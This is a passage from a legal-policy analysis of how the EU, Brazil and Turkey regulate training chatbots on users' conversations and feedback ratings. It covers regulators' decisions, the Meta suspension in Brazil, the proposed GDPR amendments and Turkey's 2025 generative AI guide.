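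The DPC treated X more severely. X had submitted its risk assessments while developing its chatbot Grok, but in 2024 the DPC went to court to stop the company from training on European users' public posts. IAPP's *Key takeaways from Ireland's DPC annual report* describes this as the first use of the DPC's power to seek an injunction. X agreed to stop using the disputed posts. The DPC later opened a formal inquiry into whether Grok's training was lawful, transparent and compatible with the posts' original purpose.

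### Necessity and expectations

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 is a better guide to conversations than these cases because it distinguishes between data a company collects from its own users and data it obtains elsewhere. It does not discuss preference training specifically, so developers have to apply its general tests to the prompts, answers and ratings they use.

The necessity test depends heavily on how well a less intrusive alternative has to work. The EDPB refers to alternatives that would achieve the purpose "just as effectively", which favours developers because they can usually argue that real conversations contain something invented ones lack. But the EDPB also cites an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice who argued, in a case about a German register of foreign nationals, that an alternative need only perform adequately. By that standard, a developer might have to switch to synthetic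 prompts or AI feedback once they were good enough, even if real conversations still produced a slightly better chatbot. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, already advise companies to consider synthetic data before they scrape personal data.

A company that deals directly with the people concerned also has the alternative of asking them first. The EDPB cites a 2024 judgment about a Dutch tennis association that had passed its members' data to sponsors for payment. The Court of Justice pointed out that the association could have asked its members beforehand. A chatbot developer could likewise ask users whenever they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The judgment concerned the disclosure of data for marketing, so it does not oblige developers to ask before training, but it makes it harder to argue that asking would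 be impractical.

The amount of data has to be proportionate too. The InstructGPT datasets were far smaller than the traffic of a popular chatbot. Newer models may need more, but a developer that wants conversations for rating can often use a sample. Removing names before raters see the text can help a developer pass the necessity test, even if someone could still identify the people involved.

In the balancing test, the EDPB asks whether users knew they were providing data so that the model could adapt. The answer may vary with the kind of feedback. Someone who corrects an answer or presses thumbs-down probably expects the company to look into the complaint, but may not expect a contractor to read the whole conversation. Someone who presses "retry" may just want a better answer, so a developer can infer very little about their expectations from the click.

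Preference training also changes the chatbot for everyone, which makes it a form of product improvement. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice accepted that product improvement could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of Meta's processing, its impact on users and that they could not reasonably expect it. That case was about Meta combining data from across its services and from other websites. A developer that clearly explains its training and uses a small, filtered sample of conversations has a better argument.

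Some safeguards the EDPB suggests would help people who never used the chatbot. A developer could let anyone report that a model has repeated their personal data and explain how to reproduce the answer, so that the developer can test ways of removing the information. It could also erase data on request even when the GDPR does not strictly require it. Marc, whose debt appeared in the example conversation, could use such a procedure if he learned that the chatbot was repeating his story.

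The EDPB did not analyse sensitive data in the opinion, but it recalled a strict rule from the 2023 Meta judgment. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, Article 9 prohibits processing the whole set unless an exception applies, even if only one item is sensitive. Chatbot logs fit this description because users type their illnesses and their questions about loans into the same box. Taken literally, the rule means that the user's mention of multiple sclerosis could bar the developer from processing the entire exchange, and perhaps everything collected along with it. A developer's best defence is to filter conversations as they arrive rather than just before training. No filter catches everything, which is one reason the European Commission has proposed a new exception.

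### Whether a trained model is anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to an anonymous model, so developers have a strong reason to claim that theirs is anonymous. The EDPB does not accept that a model is anonymous just because it consists of numbers and contains no stored conversations. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters, so the regulator has to assess whether anyone could extract them by means reasonably likely to be used. It starts from older EU guidance on anonymised datasets and checks whether someone could single out a person, link records about that person or infer information about them. The risk has to be insignificant for every person in the training data, not just on average.

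Neither the formula for reward models nor the one for DPO rewards a model for writing the prompt, so preference training does not directly push the model to reproduce what the user typed. This helps developers somewhat, but answers often repeat details from the question. If the preferred answer warns that Marc already owes €9,000, DPO makes the model more likely to write that sentence, at least when someone asks a similar question.

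A reward model outputs only a score, but an attacker who already has a copy of a conversation might guess whether the developer trained on it by comparing its score with those of slightly altered versions. This is a form of membership inference, one of the attacks that the EDPB wants regulators to consider. Others try to make a model repeat its training data or to reconstruct that data from its output. The EDPB accepts that regulators may expect different levels of testing for an internal model, as most reward models would be, than for one that anyone can query. The developer still has to consider what would happen if the internal model leaked.

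The developer bears the burden of proof and should keep records of its data sources, the measures it took to limit identification, and the attacks it tested. Resisting those attacks does not show that the model would resist others. If a regulator cannot confirm from the records that the measures were effective, it can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has ever extracted a conversation from the model.

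### If the training data were unlawful

When a developer has trained on conversations without a legal basis, a regulator can fine it, temporarily halt the processing or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the regulator can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. The EDPB thus accepts that European regulators can issue the kind of order that South Korea's PIPC gave Alipay. Proportionality depends on the risks to people, the seriousness of the breach, the volume of data, and the feasibility and cost of the remedy.

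Retraining may be enough, and it is relatively practical for preference training because a developer normally has a copy of the model from before that stage. The developer could repeat the stage from this copy without the disputed conversations, which would cost far less than training a language model from the beginning. It would also have to replace any later models built on the affected version.

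The consequences for using the model depend on whether it still contains personal data. If it does, and the same developer runs the chatbot on the basis of legitimate interest, the original breach counts against the developer in the balancing test. If a bank licenses the chatbot for customer service, the bank has to make its own check, and the EDPB expects it to consider where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. If the developer can show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, so the earlier breach does not make running it unlawful.

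This last rule could benefit a developer that broke the law. If it trains a reward model on conversations it had no right to use and then proves that the model is anonymous, a regulator can still fine it and make it erase the conversations, but the developer may keep using the reward model's scores. It would have to assess the chatbot separately, because the chatbot's training also uses prompts, which may come from users. National law can be stricter. The EDPB mentions an Italian provision that forbids the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules, although it is unclear whether this could apply to a model that no longer contains such data.

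### Supervision by recommendation

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Data Protection Commission [DPC], 2026) explains how the regulator deals with most AI products. Companies voluntarily present their plans before launch, and the regulator tries to influence the design. Between 2021 and 2025 it dealt with about 180 AI products and services. In its announcement of the report, the DPC (2026) lists Apple, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok among the companies involved, and acknowledges that most of these engagements ended in recommendations.

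The DPC identifies the use of legitimate interest for AI training as a critical area. It reports significant improvements in companies' legal bases and data minimisation. For example, Meta rewrote its legitimate interest assessment and filtered its datasets, and LinkedIn narrowed its plan. Newman (2026), in *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*, reports that a DPC commissioner said the regulator can review whether developers apply the balancing test correctly, so a company's own assessment is not final.

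Transparency was a more common problem, coming up in 72% of the supervision unit's decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Some companies had reasons for saying little. For example, criminals might evade a fraud detection system if they knew how it worked. The DPC insists that companies inform people before processing their data, and does not accept a later explanation as a substitute. It also objects to notices that are hard to find or that accompany features people do not use. A developer that mentioned human review only on an obscure help page would struggle to meet this standard.

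Supervision of this kind can change a product before it causes harm. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in the EU in July 2025, the DPC reviewed the company's risk assessment, asked for a demonstration and obtained clearer information for users, as McCann FitzGerald reports. But recommendations give courts little to review, so important questions about training remain unsettled. Italy's regulator went further and fined OpenAI, but a court annulled the fine.

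### AI agents and private messages

Companies now want to connect chatbots to people's email and messaging accounts. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, may need to read years of messages to find a booking or draft a reply. The people who wrote those messages probably don't know that an agent is reading them.

On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several companies had planned to train on data that their agents and similar tools extracted from private messages. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) does not name the companies, but reports that they have committed not to train on this data. The DPC says that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR, and considers it a serious intrusion into the lives of users and non-users. This is much firmer than its position on public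 posts, where it obtained safeguards and allowed training to proceed. No opt-out would have solved the problem for the other people in these conversations, or for the partners whose messages ended up in Iruda.

The DPC's statement covers messages that companies access through agents, and does not prohibit training on what people type into a chatbot. In practice, the difference can be small. If an agent opens and summarises an email from Marc about his debt, the stored exchange contains his private communication, and the developer should leave it out of training. The statement does not settle whether the developer may use the same email if the user retypes it into a chatbot, as part of an ordinary conversation. To keep its commitment, a company has to record where each passage in a conversation came from, and remove both the messages an agent retrieved and the answers that repeat them.

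Training on sensitive data is still under discussion. Several companies have promised not to do it, and the DPC has told the companies involved that any such training must comply with the GDPR. This could affect a lot of material, since an agent may connect to a health app as well as an inbox. The DPC also reminded people that they can opt out of training, which suggests that it still considers an opt-out adequate for much ordinary data.

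### A new article for AI training

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission expected the package to save €5 billion by 2029. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would have named legitimate interest as a possible legal basis for developing and operating AI, and a new Article 9(2)(k) would have created an exception for sensitive data that remain in AI datasets or models. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers in a joint opinion not to change the definition of personal data.

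The EU governments, meeting in the Council, deleted Article 88c from their draft in April 2026. Business groups had wanted the Council to simplify the GDPR further, and *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, called the retreat a step in completely the wrong direction. The provision came back while Ireland held the Council presidency. *KI* (2026), from noyb, the privacy organisation founded by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, attacked a leaked Irish draft. In October the governments adopted a version of the provision as Article 88bis. The Council entries below follow KIberblick's account.

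| | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate interest for AI** | Possible, case by case | Named in Article 88c, with a balancing test | Named in Article 88bis, with a balancing test |
| **Right to object** | For reasons relating to the person's situation, mainly where the basis is legitimate interest | Unconditional | The existing right, but whatever the legal basis |
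| **Sensitive data in training sets** | Only under an existing Article 9 exception | New exception for data that remain despite efforts to avoid them | Narrow exception for incidental, leftover data |
| **Pseudonymised data held by someone who cannot identify the person** | Depends on the circumstances | Outside the definition of personal data for that holder | Not personal data for that holder, unless it is a processor |

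Article 88bis would change less for ordinary conversations than either side sometimes suggests, because developers already rely on legitimate interest and would still have to weigh it against people's rights. The extended right to object could matter more. A developer that used its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their conversations would have to let them object, which the GDPR does not require today.

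The exception for sensitive data would solve part of the problem with mixed logs. One mention of an illness would no longer necessarily make a whole dataset unlawful, provided the developer had not set out to collect such information. A developer that found such information would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Human rating makes such discoveries likely. The contractor in the earlier example would read that the user has multiple sclerosis, and the developer could then hardly leave that detail in the training entry. The exception would be little help to a company that selects medical conversations to improve its chatbot's health advice, because it would be collecting sensitive data on purpose.

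Under the rule on pseudonymised data, a company that bought conversations without names, and had no way of identifying anyone, could treat them as non-personal. A rating company that received the same conversations and worked on the developer's instructions could not treat them that way, because it would be a processor. If the buyer passed the conversations on to someone who could identify the users, the GDPR would apply again.

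Supporters of the change want legal certainty and see legitimate interest as the realistic legal basis for training. CIPL (2025), a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, argues that it is often the most appropriate basis and lets companies innovate responsibly. The developer could not get consent from people like Marc, whom it cannot identify. The Irish minister Helen McEntee defended the Council's position as simplification that keeps high standards of privacy, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

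Opponents fear that the balancing test will become a formality. noyb argues that the Council's text would automatically treat companies' interest in AI as overriding, even for people who had never been customers and messages they wrote decades ago. It calls this "digital expropriation" and considers the added safeguards worthless because the GDPR already contains them. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), Schrems warns that everything people have ever entered into digital systems would be available to AI companies. noyb also expects the change to favour large American companies, which have far more stored data than their European competitors.

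noyb's reading of the balancing test goes further than KIberblick's. KIberblick argues that the test remains because it is part of the legal basis that the new article refers to. But noyb has a point about how the test might work in practice, because regulators may find it harder to tell a company that its interest does not outweigh people's rights if the law expressly names AI training as something legitimate interest can cover. The Commission's unconditional right to object would have offset some of this. Replacing it with the existing right leaves users in a weaker position, since a chatbot user would have to give reasons relating to their own situation unless the developer voluntarily offered a simple opt-out switch.

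Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI article. Both accounts could be right, since the German objections that Rudl and KIberblick describe mainly concern trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

The European Parliament may be harder to convince. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) found the Parliament's political camps still far apart. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the planned changes, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS.

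## Brazil: the suspension of Meta's AI training

Meta paused its European training plan in June 2024 after the Irish regulator raised concerns, but it went ahead in Brazil. Six days after the new policy took effect there, Brazil's data protection authority, the Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD), ordered the company to stop. The ANPD let Meta resume two months later, after the company agreed to give people more information and make it easier to object. The ANPD did not settle in either decision whether legitimate interest is a valid legal basis for training AI.

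### The July 2024 order

According to Migalhas' *Caso ANPD VS META*, Meta changed its privacy policy worldwide on 22 May 2024 so it could train its language model Llama 3 on whatever people posted on Facebook and Instagram, including photos, videos and captions. Only private messages were exempt. In Brazil, which had 102 million active Facebook users, the change took effect on 26 June. That day, the consumer institute Idec (2024) complained to the ANPD and two other authorities that Meta would train on people's data indefinitely, without a specific purpose or their consent.

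The ANPD opened an inspection on its own initiative and issued its order on 2 July. Campos Thomaz's *ANPD orders precautionary suspension of processing of personal data* (2024) notes that the order covered all Meta products and extended to people who did not use them, since their names and faces can appear in other people's posts. Meta would have to pay 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it failed to comply. A year of fines would have totaled about 18 million reais, which Meta could easily afford.

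The order was a preventive measure, meant to avert serious harm while the inspection continued. It was binding on Meta, but the ANPD had identified only potential breaches of Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD. *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, describes four: Meta may have lacked a valid legal basis, told people too little, made it too hard to object, and failed to protect children.

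Meta had notified European users by email and in its apps, but Brazilians could learn of the change only from its online privacy centre. Article 10 of the LGPD requires a company that relies on legitimate interest to be transparent about what it does with the data. Under the ANPD's guide to legitimate interest, the company should state the purpose and duration of the processing, people's rights, and how to exercise them. The regulator's inspectors were particularly concerned about people without a Meta account, who were even less likely to find out.

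Objecting was also harder in Brazil than in Europe. An Instagram user had to take eight actions, according to Azevedo Sette's *AI and Personal Data*. The ANPD compared this with its cookie guidelines, which call for simple and intuitive controls. It also noted that it had recommended changes to Meta's privacy policy in 2021.

Article 14 of the LGPD allows companies to process the data of children and adolescents only in their best interests. A company can still rely on legitimate interest, but it must document what it considers the child's best interest to be and how it weighed that against its own. It must also show that the processing does not disproportionately affect children's rights or expose them to excessive risk. Meta's policy did not explain how AI training would benefit children and included no measures to reduce the risks to them. Desinformante's *Nota 004.2024. Decisao da ANPD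 sobre IA generativa* (2024) supported the order, arguing that children must not be commercially exploited and that there was no firm commitment to exclude their data.

### Why legitimate interest fails for sensitive data

Under the LGPD, legitimate interest is a legal basis for processing ordinary data (Article 7) but not sensitive data (Article 11). A company needs specific and prominent consent to process sensitive data, unless it can show that the processing is indispensable for one of seven other purposes.

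None of the seven purposes fits commercial AI training well. One is research, but only by a research body, which the LGPD defines as a public or non-profit institution. The start-up Scatter Lab, which called its chatbot training scientific research in South Korea, could not have used this exception in Brazil. Another is the exercise of rights, including rights under a contract. A chatbot developer might argue that it needs a user's health details to provide the answer it has promised, but it can give that answer without training on the exchange.

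The ANPD reasoned that public posts, photos and recordings might reveal people's political, religious and sexual preferences, and that Meta therefore could not rely on legitimate interest for all of them. Article 11 expressly extends to processing that reveals sensitive data and may harm the person, so it can cover a photo that reveals someone's religion without a caption stating it. The article also lacks the GDPR's exception for sensitive data that people have manifestly made public themselves, so Meta could not rely on the posts being public.

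The ANPD then considered the case in which Meta's training involved no sensitive data. Article 10 requires a company relying on legitimate interest to respect people's legitimate expectations. Brazilians had posted mainly to keep in touch with family and friends, in some cases long before the policy changed, and the ANPD argued that they could not have expected Meta to train a model on those posts. It added that a company can meet people's expectations only if it explains its plans clearly and gives them an effective way to exercise their rights.

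Better notices and a simpler form can strengthen Meta's case for using ordinary data by changing what people expect. Meta would still need another legal basis for sensitive data, because Article 11 does not include legitimate interest.

### What users tell a chatbot without being asked

The order concerned public posts, but the reasoning about sensitive data applies at least as strongly to user conversations. Users may reveal their health status by asking whether grapefruit interferes with an HIV drug, their religion by asking how to fast during Ramadan while working night shifts, or their sexual orientation when a woman asks for help with an anniversary card for her wife. The developer did not ask for this information, but Article 11 has no exception for sensitive data that people volunteer.

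The developer could ask for consent. A general agreement at sign-up would not be specific enough, because users do not yet know what they will discuss. A request that appears when someone mentions an illness would be better, but the developer's software would have to detect the illness first, which is itself processing of sensitive data. Frequent requests would also annoy people, and many would probably refuse.

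Filtering is the more practical option, and it works best for obvious terms such as the name of a drug. The anniversary card is harder to filter because it contains no word that a simple filter would flag, and it reveals the writer's sexuality only in combination with her gender. A filter that removes every passage from which someone could infer a belief, an illness or a sexual orientation will also remove much of what makes real conversations useful for preference training, while a less strict filter will leave some sensitive data in place.

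The LGPD treats such information as sensitive only when it is linked to a person, so a developer that properly anonymises a conversation can use it. The question about grapefruit is easy to anonymise, but a long account of a divorce in a small town may be impossible to anonymise without rewriting it.

The argument about expectations is less clear for chatbot conversations. Users deal with the developer directly, whereas someone who posted holiday photos in 2012 could not have foreseen a language model. But people may also tell a chatbot things in confidence that they would never post.

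### Meta's challenge and the August decision

BOOM's *Meta Faces Suspension Of AI Privacy Policy In Brazil* reports that Meta said it was disappointed and called the order a "setback for innovation" that would delay the benefits of AI. The LGPD gives this argument some support, since Article 2 names economic and technological development and innovation among the law's foundations. But the article also lists privacy, so these foundations do not exempt a company from needing a legal basis.

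In its formal request for reconsideration, Meta asked the ANPD to lift the suspension or at least give it more time to certify that it had complied. On 10 July, the ANPD refused to lift the suspension because Meta had proposed ways to reduce the risks but had neither set a date for introducing them nor shown that any were in place. The ANPD did extend the deadline for certification, accepting that Meta was technically unable to confirm a full stop within the original five working days. It also gave Meta five more working days to submit a plan with a timetable.

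Meta submitted the plan, and on 30 August the ANPD lifted the suspension for adults' data. The decision does not set out the plan in full, so the table below follows the Future of Privacy Forum's account of what the regulator accepted.

| Concern in July | Position from 30 August | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Meta would pseudonymise data during pre-training and protect them against re-identification | Whether legitimate interest can support AI training, including on sensitive data |
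| **Transparency** | Emails and app notifications at least 30 days before the new processing, a clearer privacy policy and website banners | Whether Meta had already trained on Brazilians' data, and what would happen to them |
| **Objection** | An easily accessible link to the form for users and non-users, with "fewer clicks" | How simple the process has to be |
| **Children's data** | Training on the data of anyone under 18 stayed barred | How Meta would find and exclude these data |

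Meta began sending the notices on 3 September, according to Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024), so the 30-day period ran until early October. Brazilians now had roughly the same advance notice and opt-out that Meta offered in Europe, but with a stricter rule for minors.

The ANPD's treatment of sensitive data is hard to reconcile with its July reasoning. Brazilians' posts still revealed their religion and politics, and data about someone's religion are still sensitive when pseudonymised. To lift a preventive measure, the regulator only needed to find that the urgent risk was gone. It seems to have decided that the safeguards had removed that risk, and left the legal basis to the main inspection, which was still under way when the Future of Privacy Forum published its analysis. A developer that cites the August decision as approval of legitimate interest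 is therefore overstating it.

The pseudonymisation commitment also covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to continue text. By its terms, it would not apply if Meta later used Brazilian conversations for preference training.

The ban on minors' data would be especially hard to apply to conversations. A company can exclude accounts whose owners give an age under 18, but some children lie about their age, and adults talk about children. A father who asks how to help his ten-year-old son with epilepsy puts a child's health data into an adult's account. Under a ban like the one on Meta, the developer would have to remove the son's details even if the father consented to training on his own data.

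### The generative AI study

The ANPD's Meta decisions bind only Meta, and its guides are not binding in themselves. But in those decisions the regulator used the guides' advice on legitimate interest and cookies to judge whether Meta had probably broken the law, so another developer that ignores the same advice risks a similar order.

Costa, Cebrian and colleagues (2026) deal more directly with chatbots in *Generative artificial intelligence*, a study they wrote in 2023 for the ANPD's internal use. The regulator released it in late 2024 and has since published an English edition. Furtado, in *What Brazil's ANPD expects from companies using generative AI*, advises companies not to overlook the study. But it carries less weight than the guides because its series is not intended to establish institutional positions.

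The study notes that users paste emails, medical records and business documents into chatbots, often without understanding the risks. It finds that users lack clear and accessible information about what happens to these data, and questions whether making them responsible for protecting the data is enough. But it warns that a user who enters other people's data may, depending on the context, be legally responsible for processing them. This is more likely to apply to an accountant who uploads a client's tax return than to someone who asks for advice about a friend.

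Costa and colleagues also discuss fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. If a developer builds that dataset from chatbot exchanges, personal data can enter a continuous cycle. A user's details shape an answer, the exchange goes into a training set, and conversations with the new model provide data for the next round. This cycle makes it hard to say when the developer has finished with the data and should delete them, and hard to withdraw consent. They do not propose a solution, but they consider everyone in the supply chain accountable until the data have been permanently deleted.

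Costa and colleagues describe an assistant that Banco do Brasil developed, based on the model behind ChatGPT, for employees to consult when customers call about mortgages, car loans or credit cards. The bank planned to keep updating it through use and further training. A customer who explains why they have fallen behind on a loan could therefore contribute to the training data without using the assistant. Costa and colleagues do not examine this possibility.

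### Planned rules and later enforcement

The ANPD has been preparing binding rules on AI for several years. It put the subject on its 2025–26 agenda and consulted the public, but now proposes to carry the work on generative AI over to 2027–28 (ANPD, 2026). It has also narrowed the project because the subject proved complex. The remaining topics are when developers may rely on legitimate interest to train and run generative AI, what safeguards they need for sensitive data, and how to ensure transparency and protect people's rights. The August decision left the first two questions open for Meta.

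The regulator has since gained powers. A law of February 2026 made it a full regulatory agency, now called the Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD), and it also enforces Brazil's new law on children's safety online. A decree under the children's safety law sets requirements for chatbots that children are likely to use. The ANPD plans to write rules for these chatbots on matters such as emotional dependence, manipulation and making clear that the child is talking to a machine, but not on whether companies may train on what children say.

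The ANPD's enforcement has also become more expensive for companies. On 25 August 2026 it fined TikTok 153.7 million reais for failing to protect children's and adolescents' data (ANPD, 2026). The LGPD caps fines at 50 million reais per infringement, so the total presumably covers several infringements. Unlike the Meta order, the fine punished established violations, though these apparently did not involve AI training. ANPD's *Voto de Diretor(a) Relator(a)* (2026) also refers to a requirement for effective age checks. A chatbot developer would need such checks if it had to keep minors' conversations out of training.

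AI is one of the ANPD's four inspection priorities for 2026–27. In a note on Grok, X's chatbot, the ANPD identified risks in the large amounts of personal data used for training and in the system's ability to imitate real people's faces and voices. Executive Digest's *Justiça brasileira proíbe Meta de utilizar conteúdos da imprensa para treinar IA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a Brazilian court barred Meta from collecting content for AI training from news outlets linked to three press associations. That order protects publishers rather than chatbot users.

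Ratings are largely absent from the Brazilian debate. The study discusses training on prompts and answers, but not thumbs-up clicks, corrections or paid raters. It mentions reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, only as a possible way to improve AI at mathematics, not as a way to train chatbots on people's preferences. The LGPD's definitions are still broad enough to cover ratings. If a user gives a thumbs-up to advice about an HIV drug and the developer stores the click with the answer and the user's account, the record reveals something about that person's health. The developer would then need specific consent or another Article 11 ground to train on the record, even after deleting the original question.

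## Turkey: consent, legitimate interest and the 2025 guide

Turkey's regulator, the Personal Data Protection Authority, has dealt with human feedback more directly than Brazil's. On 24 November 2025 it published a guide to generative AI, a set of 15 questions and answers that mentions reinforcement learning with human feedback by name. The guide interprets Law No. 6698, the KVKK, and adds no binding rules. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Personal Data Protection Guidelines*, Gürkaynak, Yıldız Özgökçen and colleagues nevertheless treat the guide as a clear sign of the regulator's enforcement priorities, and warn that companies that ignore it are more likely to face investigations and fines.

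### Explicit consent and its alternatives

Turkey's constitution allows personal data to be processed only where a law permits it or the person gives explicit consent, as Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2024* (2024) explains. Article 5 of the KVKK has the same structure. It prohibits processing without explicit consent, then lists seven alternatives to consent, including contract and legitimate interest.

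The booklet *Kişisel Verilerin İşlenme Şartları* (conditions for processing personal data) advises companies to check the other conditions in the list before turning to consent. If a company asks for consent it does not need, people will assume that refusing stops the processing. The booklet's example of a legitimate interest is an employer that uses staff data to award loyalty bonuses, which is very different from training a chatbot.

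Like the GDPR, Article 3 requires consent to be specific, informed and freely given. Consent does not have to be in writing, and people can withdraw it, as the regulator explains in *Kişisel Verilerin Korunması Kanunu Hakkında Sıkça Sorulan Sorular* (2018), its answers to common questions about the law.

Suppose a chatbot's sign-up page has a single box for both accepting the privacy notice and agreeing to the use of one's data "to provide and improve the service". The words "improve the service" do not identify training as a specific matter. Anyone who objects to training cannot use the chatbot, so the consent is hardly free. The box also combines the privacy notice with the consent, although the regulator expects companies to keep them separate, according to *Turkish DPA Publishes Guideline On Generative Artificial Intelligence And Personal Data Protection* (Temizer, 2025). A second box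 just for training, unticked by default and with no effect on access to the chatbot, would avoid most of these problems.

Even a well-designed box might not satisfy the regulator. Gürkaynak and colleagues report that the regulator doubts consent to AI training can be informed and free when the systems are so complex and their future uses so hard to predict. If the consent is invalid, everything the company did with the data afterwards may be unlawful. The regulator therefore encourages companies to consider a contract or legitimate interest instead.

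This advice does not help with sensitive data. Turkey changed its rules on these data in March 2024 to bring them closer to the GDPR, as CMS's *Türkiye adopts new legal framework for cross-border transfer of personal data* describes, but Article 6 still does not allow processing based on a contract or legitimate interest. Its exceptions cover matters such as healthcare, employment duties and legal claims. A developer that wants to train on a user's account of an illness therefore has to rely on explicit consent, which is the legal basis the regulator trusts least for training, so removing the illness from the record is safer.

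The Turkish list of sensitive data is also longer than the EU's. It includes people's appearance and dress, their membership of any association or foundation, and their criminal convictions. If a woman asks what to wear with her headscarf to a job interview, her question is sensitive both because it reveals her religion and because it describes her clothes.

### What the guide asks of developers who use feedback

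*Navigating Generative Artificial Intelligence And Personal Data Protection In Türkiye* (Ceyhan, 2026) summarises the guide's description of how developers build a chatbot. They may collect training data from users' prompts, among other sources. They then fine-tune the model, in some cases with human feedback, so that it understands context better, follows their policies and produces less harmful output. After launch, they continue to use feedback to improve it. The regulator warns that the people involved in fine-tuning can introduce bias. It also mentions that generative AI can produce synthetic data for training and testing when real data are sensitive or unavailable.

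The summaries of the guide contain no separate rule for ratings or thumbs-up clicks, so developers have to work out their duties from the general answers. The most important of these concerns the legal basis. According to Temizer, the regulator distinguishes four uses of data in a language model, each of which may need its own legal condition:

- processing what the user types in order to run the model;
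- using what the user types to develop the model;
- using the model's answers to personalise the conversation;
- using the model's answers to develop the model.

Preference training involves the second and fourth uses, because it needs both the prompt and the answers. A contract can cover the first use, processing a prompt to answer it, since a chatbot cannot answer a question without processing it. Training is much harder to justify as necessary for the contract when the user would get the same answer without it. For ordinary data, this leaves legitimate interest, with a balancing test similar to the EU's.

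The developer also has to describe its purpose precisely. The regulator considers phrases such as "to develop our database" unlawfully vague, and even "developing the GenAI model" too broad. The phrase "new service development", which Scatter Lab relied on in South Korea, would presumably be too vague as well. A developer could say that contractors compare two answers to a sample of conversations and that it uses their choices to train a model that scores answers. If it starts doing this after launch, it has to inform users again because the purpose has changed.

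The principle of accuracy is awkward to apply to preference training. The regulator wants developers to find and remove misleading or unverifiable information in their training data, and points out that an answer can contain personal data even when the prompt does not. But each comparison needs a worse answer, and that answer is often worse because it is false. Suppose a chatbot wrongly claims that a named doctor has lost her licence, and a rater rejects the answer. The developer then stores the false claim to train the model not to repeat it. The developer could replace the doctor's name with an invented one and keep most of the example's training value.

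On minimisation, Gürkaynak and colleagues report that the regulator does not accept the technical needs of AI as an excuse for indiscriminate collection. It prefers anonymised or synthetic data where possible, particularly for training and testing. Because of the qualifier "where possible", developers could argue that synthetic conversations miss things that real users ask. A developer that claims to use only anonymised conversations must be able to show this with objective, technical criteria. Otherwise, the KVKK still applies.

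### Roles, retention and children

The regulator decides who is a controller by looking at who actually determines the purposes and means of the processing, whatever the contract says. As under the GDPR, a rating company that keeps conversations to train its own quality-control software becomes a controller for that use. It is harder to decide who the controller is when a Turkish company builds a service on another developer's closed model, because the company may not know what happens to its customers' conversations. Ceyhan reports that the regulator takes this lack of access and control into account.

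The guide sets no fixed retention period. Developers must choose periods they can justify, regularly review the data they hold, and have a policy for destroying it. Preference training arguably calls for more than one period. Once a contractor has compared two answers, the developer may still need the comparison for training, but it has little reason to keep the contractor's copy of the conversation.

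People's rights apply to training data, fine-tuning and model outputs as well as to the questions they type. Mondaq's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Personal Data Protection Guide Published* reports that the regulator urges controllers to keep records, through methods such as data mapping or labelling, so that these rights work in practice. A developer that labels each training entry with a code for its source conversation can delete the entry on request, but the label also keeps the entry linked to a person.

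The KVKK does not give Turkish users a right to object to training, and the 2025 guide cannot add one because it is not binding. Users can demand that their data be erased once the reason for processing it has ended, but a developer can argue that the reason still applies while it is training models.

Temizer's account of the guide includes nothing specific about children, and the KVKK sets no age at which children can consent for themselves. The regulator has still penalised companies for mishandling children's data. In 2024 it fined Instagram 11.5 million lira, partly for turning children's private accounts into business accounts without proper age checks or parental consent. Yazıcıoğlu, İslamoğlu Bayer and colleagues (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, knew of no larger fine from the regulator at the time.

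### A Turkish conversation rated in Kenya

Suppose a woman in Izmir asks a chatbot how to persuade her brother to repay a loan. The chatbot's American developer stores the conversation with a separate cloud provider in the United States. The developer also sends a copy to a rating company in Kenya, which passes some of the work to a subcontractor in Uganda.

The KVKK's exemption for personal activity is narrower than the GDPR's, so the brother's position differs slightly from that of Marc, the indebted friend in the French example. The exemption covers only activities that concern the person or family members in the same home, and only if the person does not pass the data to third parties. If the brother lives elsewhere, his sister may, on a strict reading, need a legal basis for telling the chatbot about his debt, though a regulator is unlikely to pursue her for it.

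Since the 2024 amendments, Article 9 has allowed a company to transfer personal data abroad by one of three routes: a decision that the destination protects data adequately, an appropriate safeguard such as a standard contract, or an exception for occasional transfers. The company also needs a legal basis for the processing itself. The regulator's board does not appear to have recognised any country as adequate so far, so companies mostly have to use appropriate safeguards.

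| Step | Transfer abroad? | What Article 9 requires |
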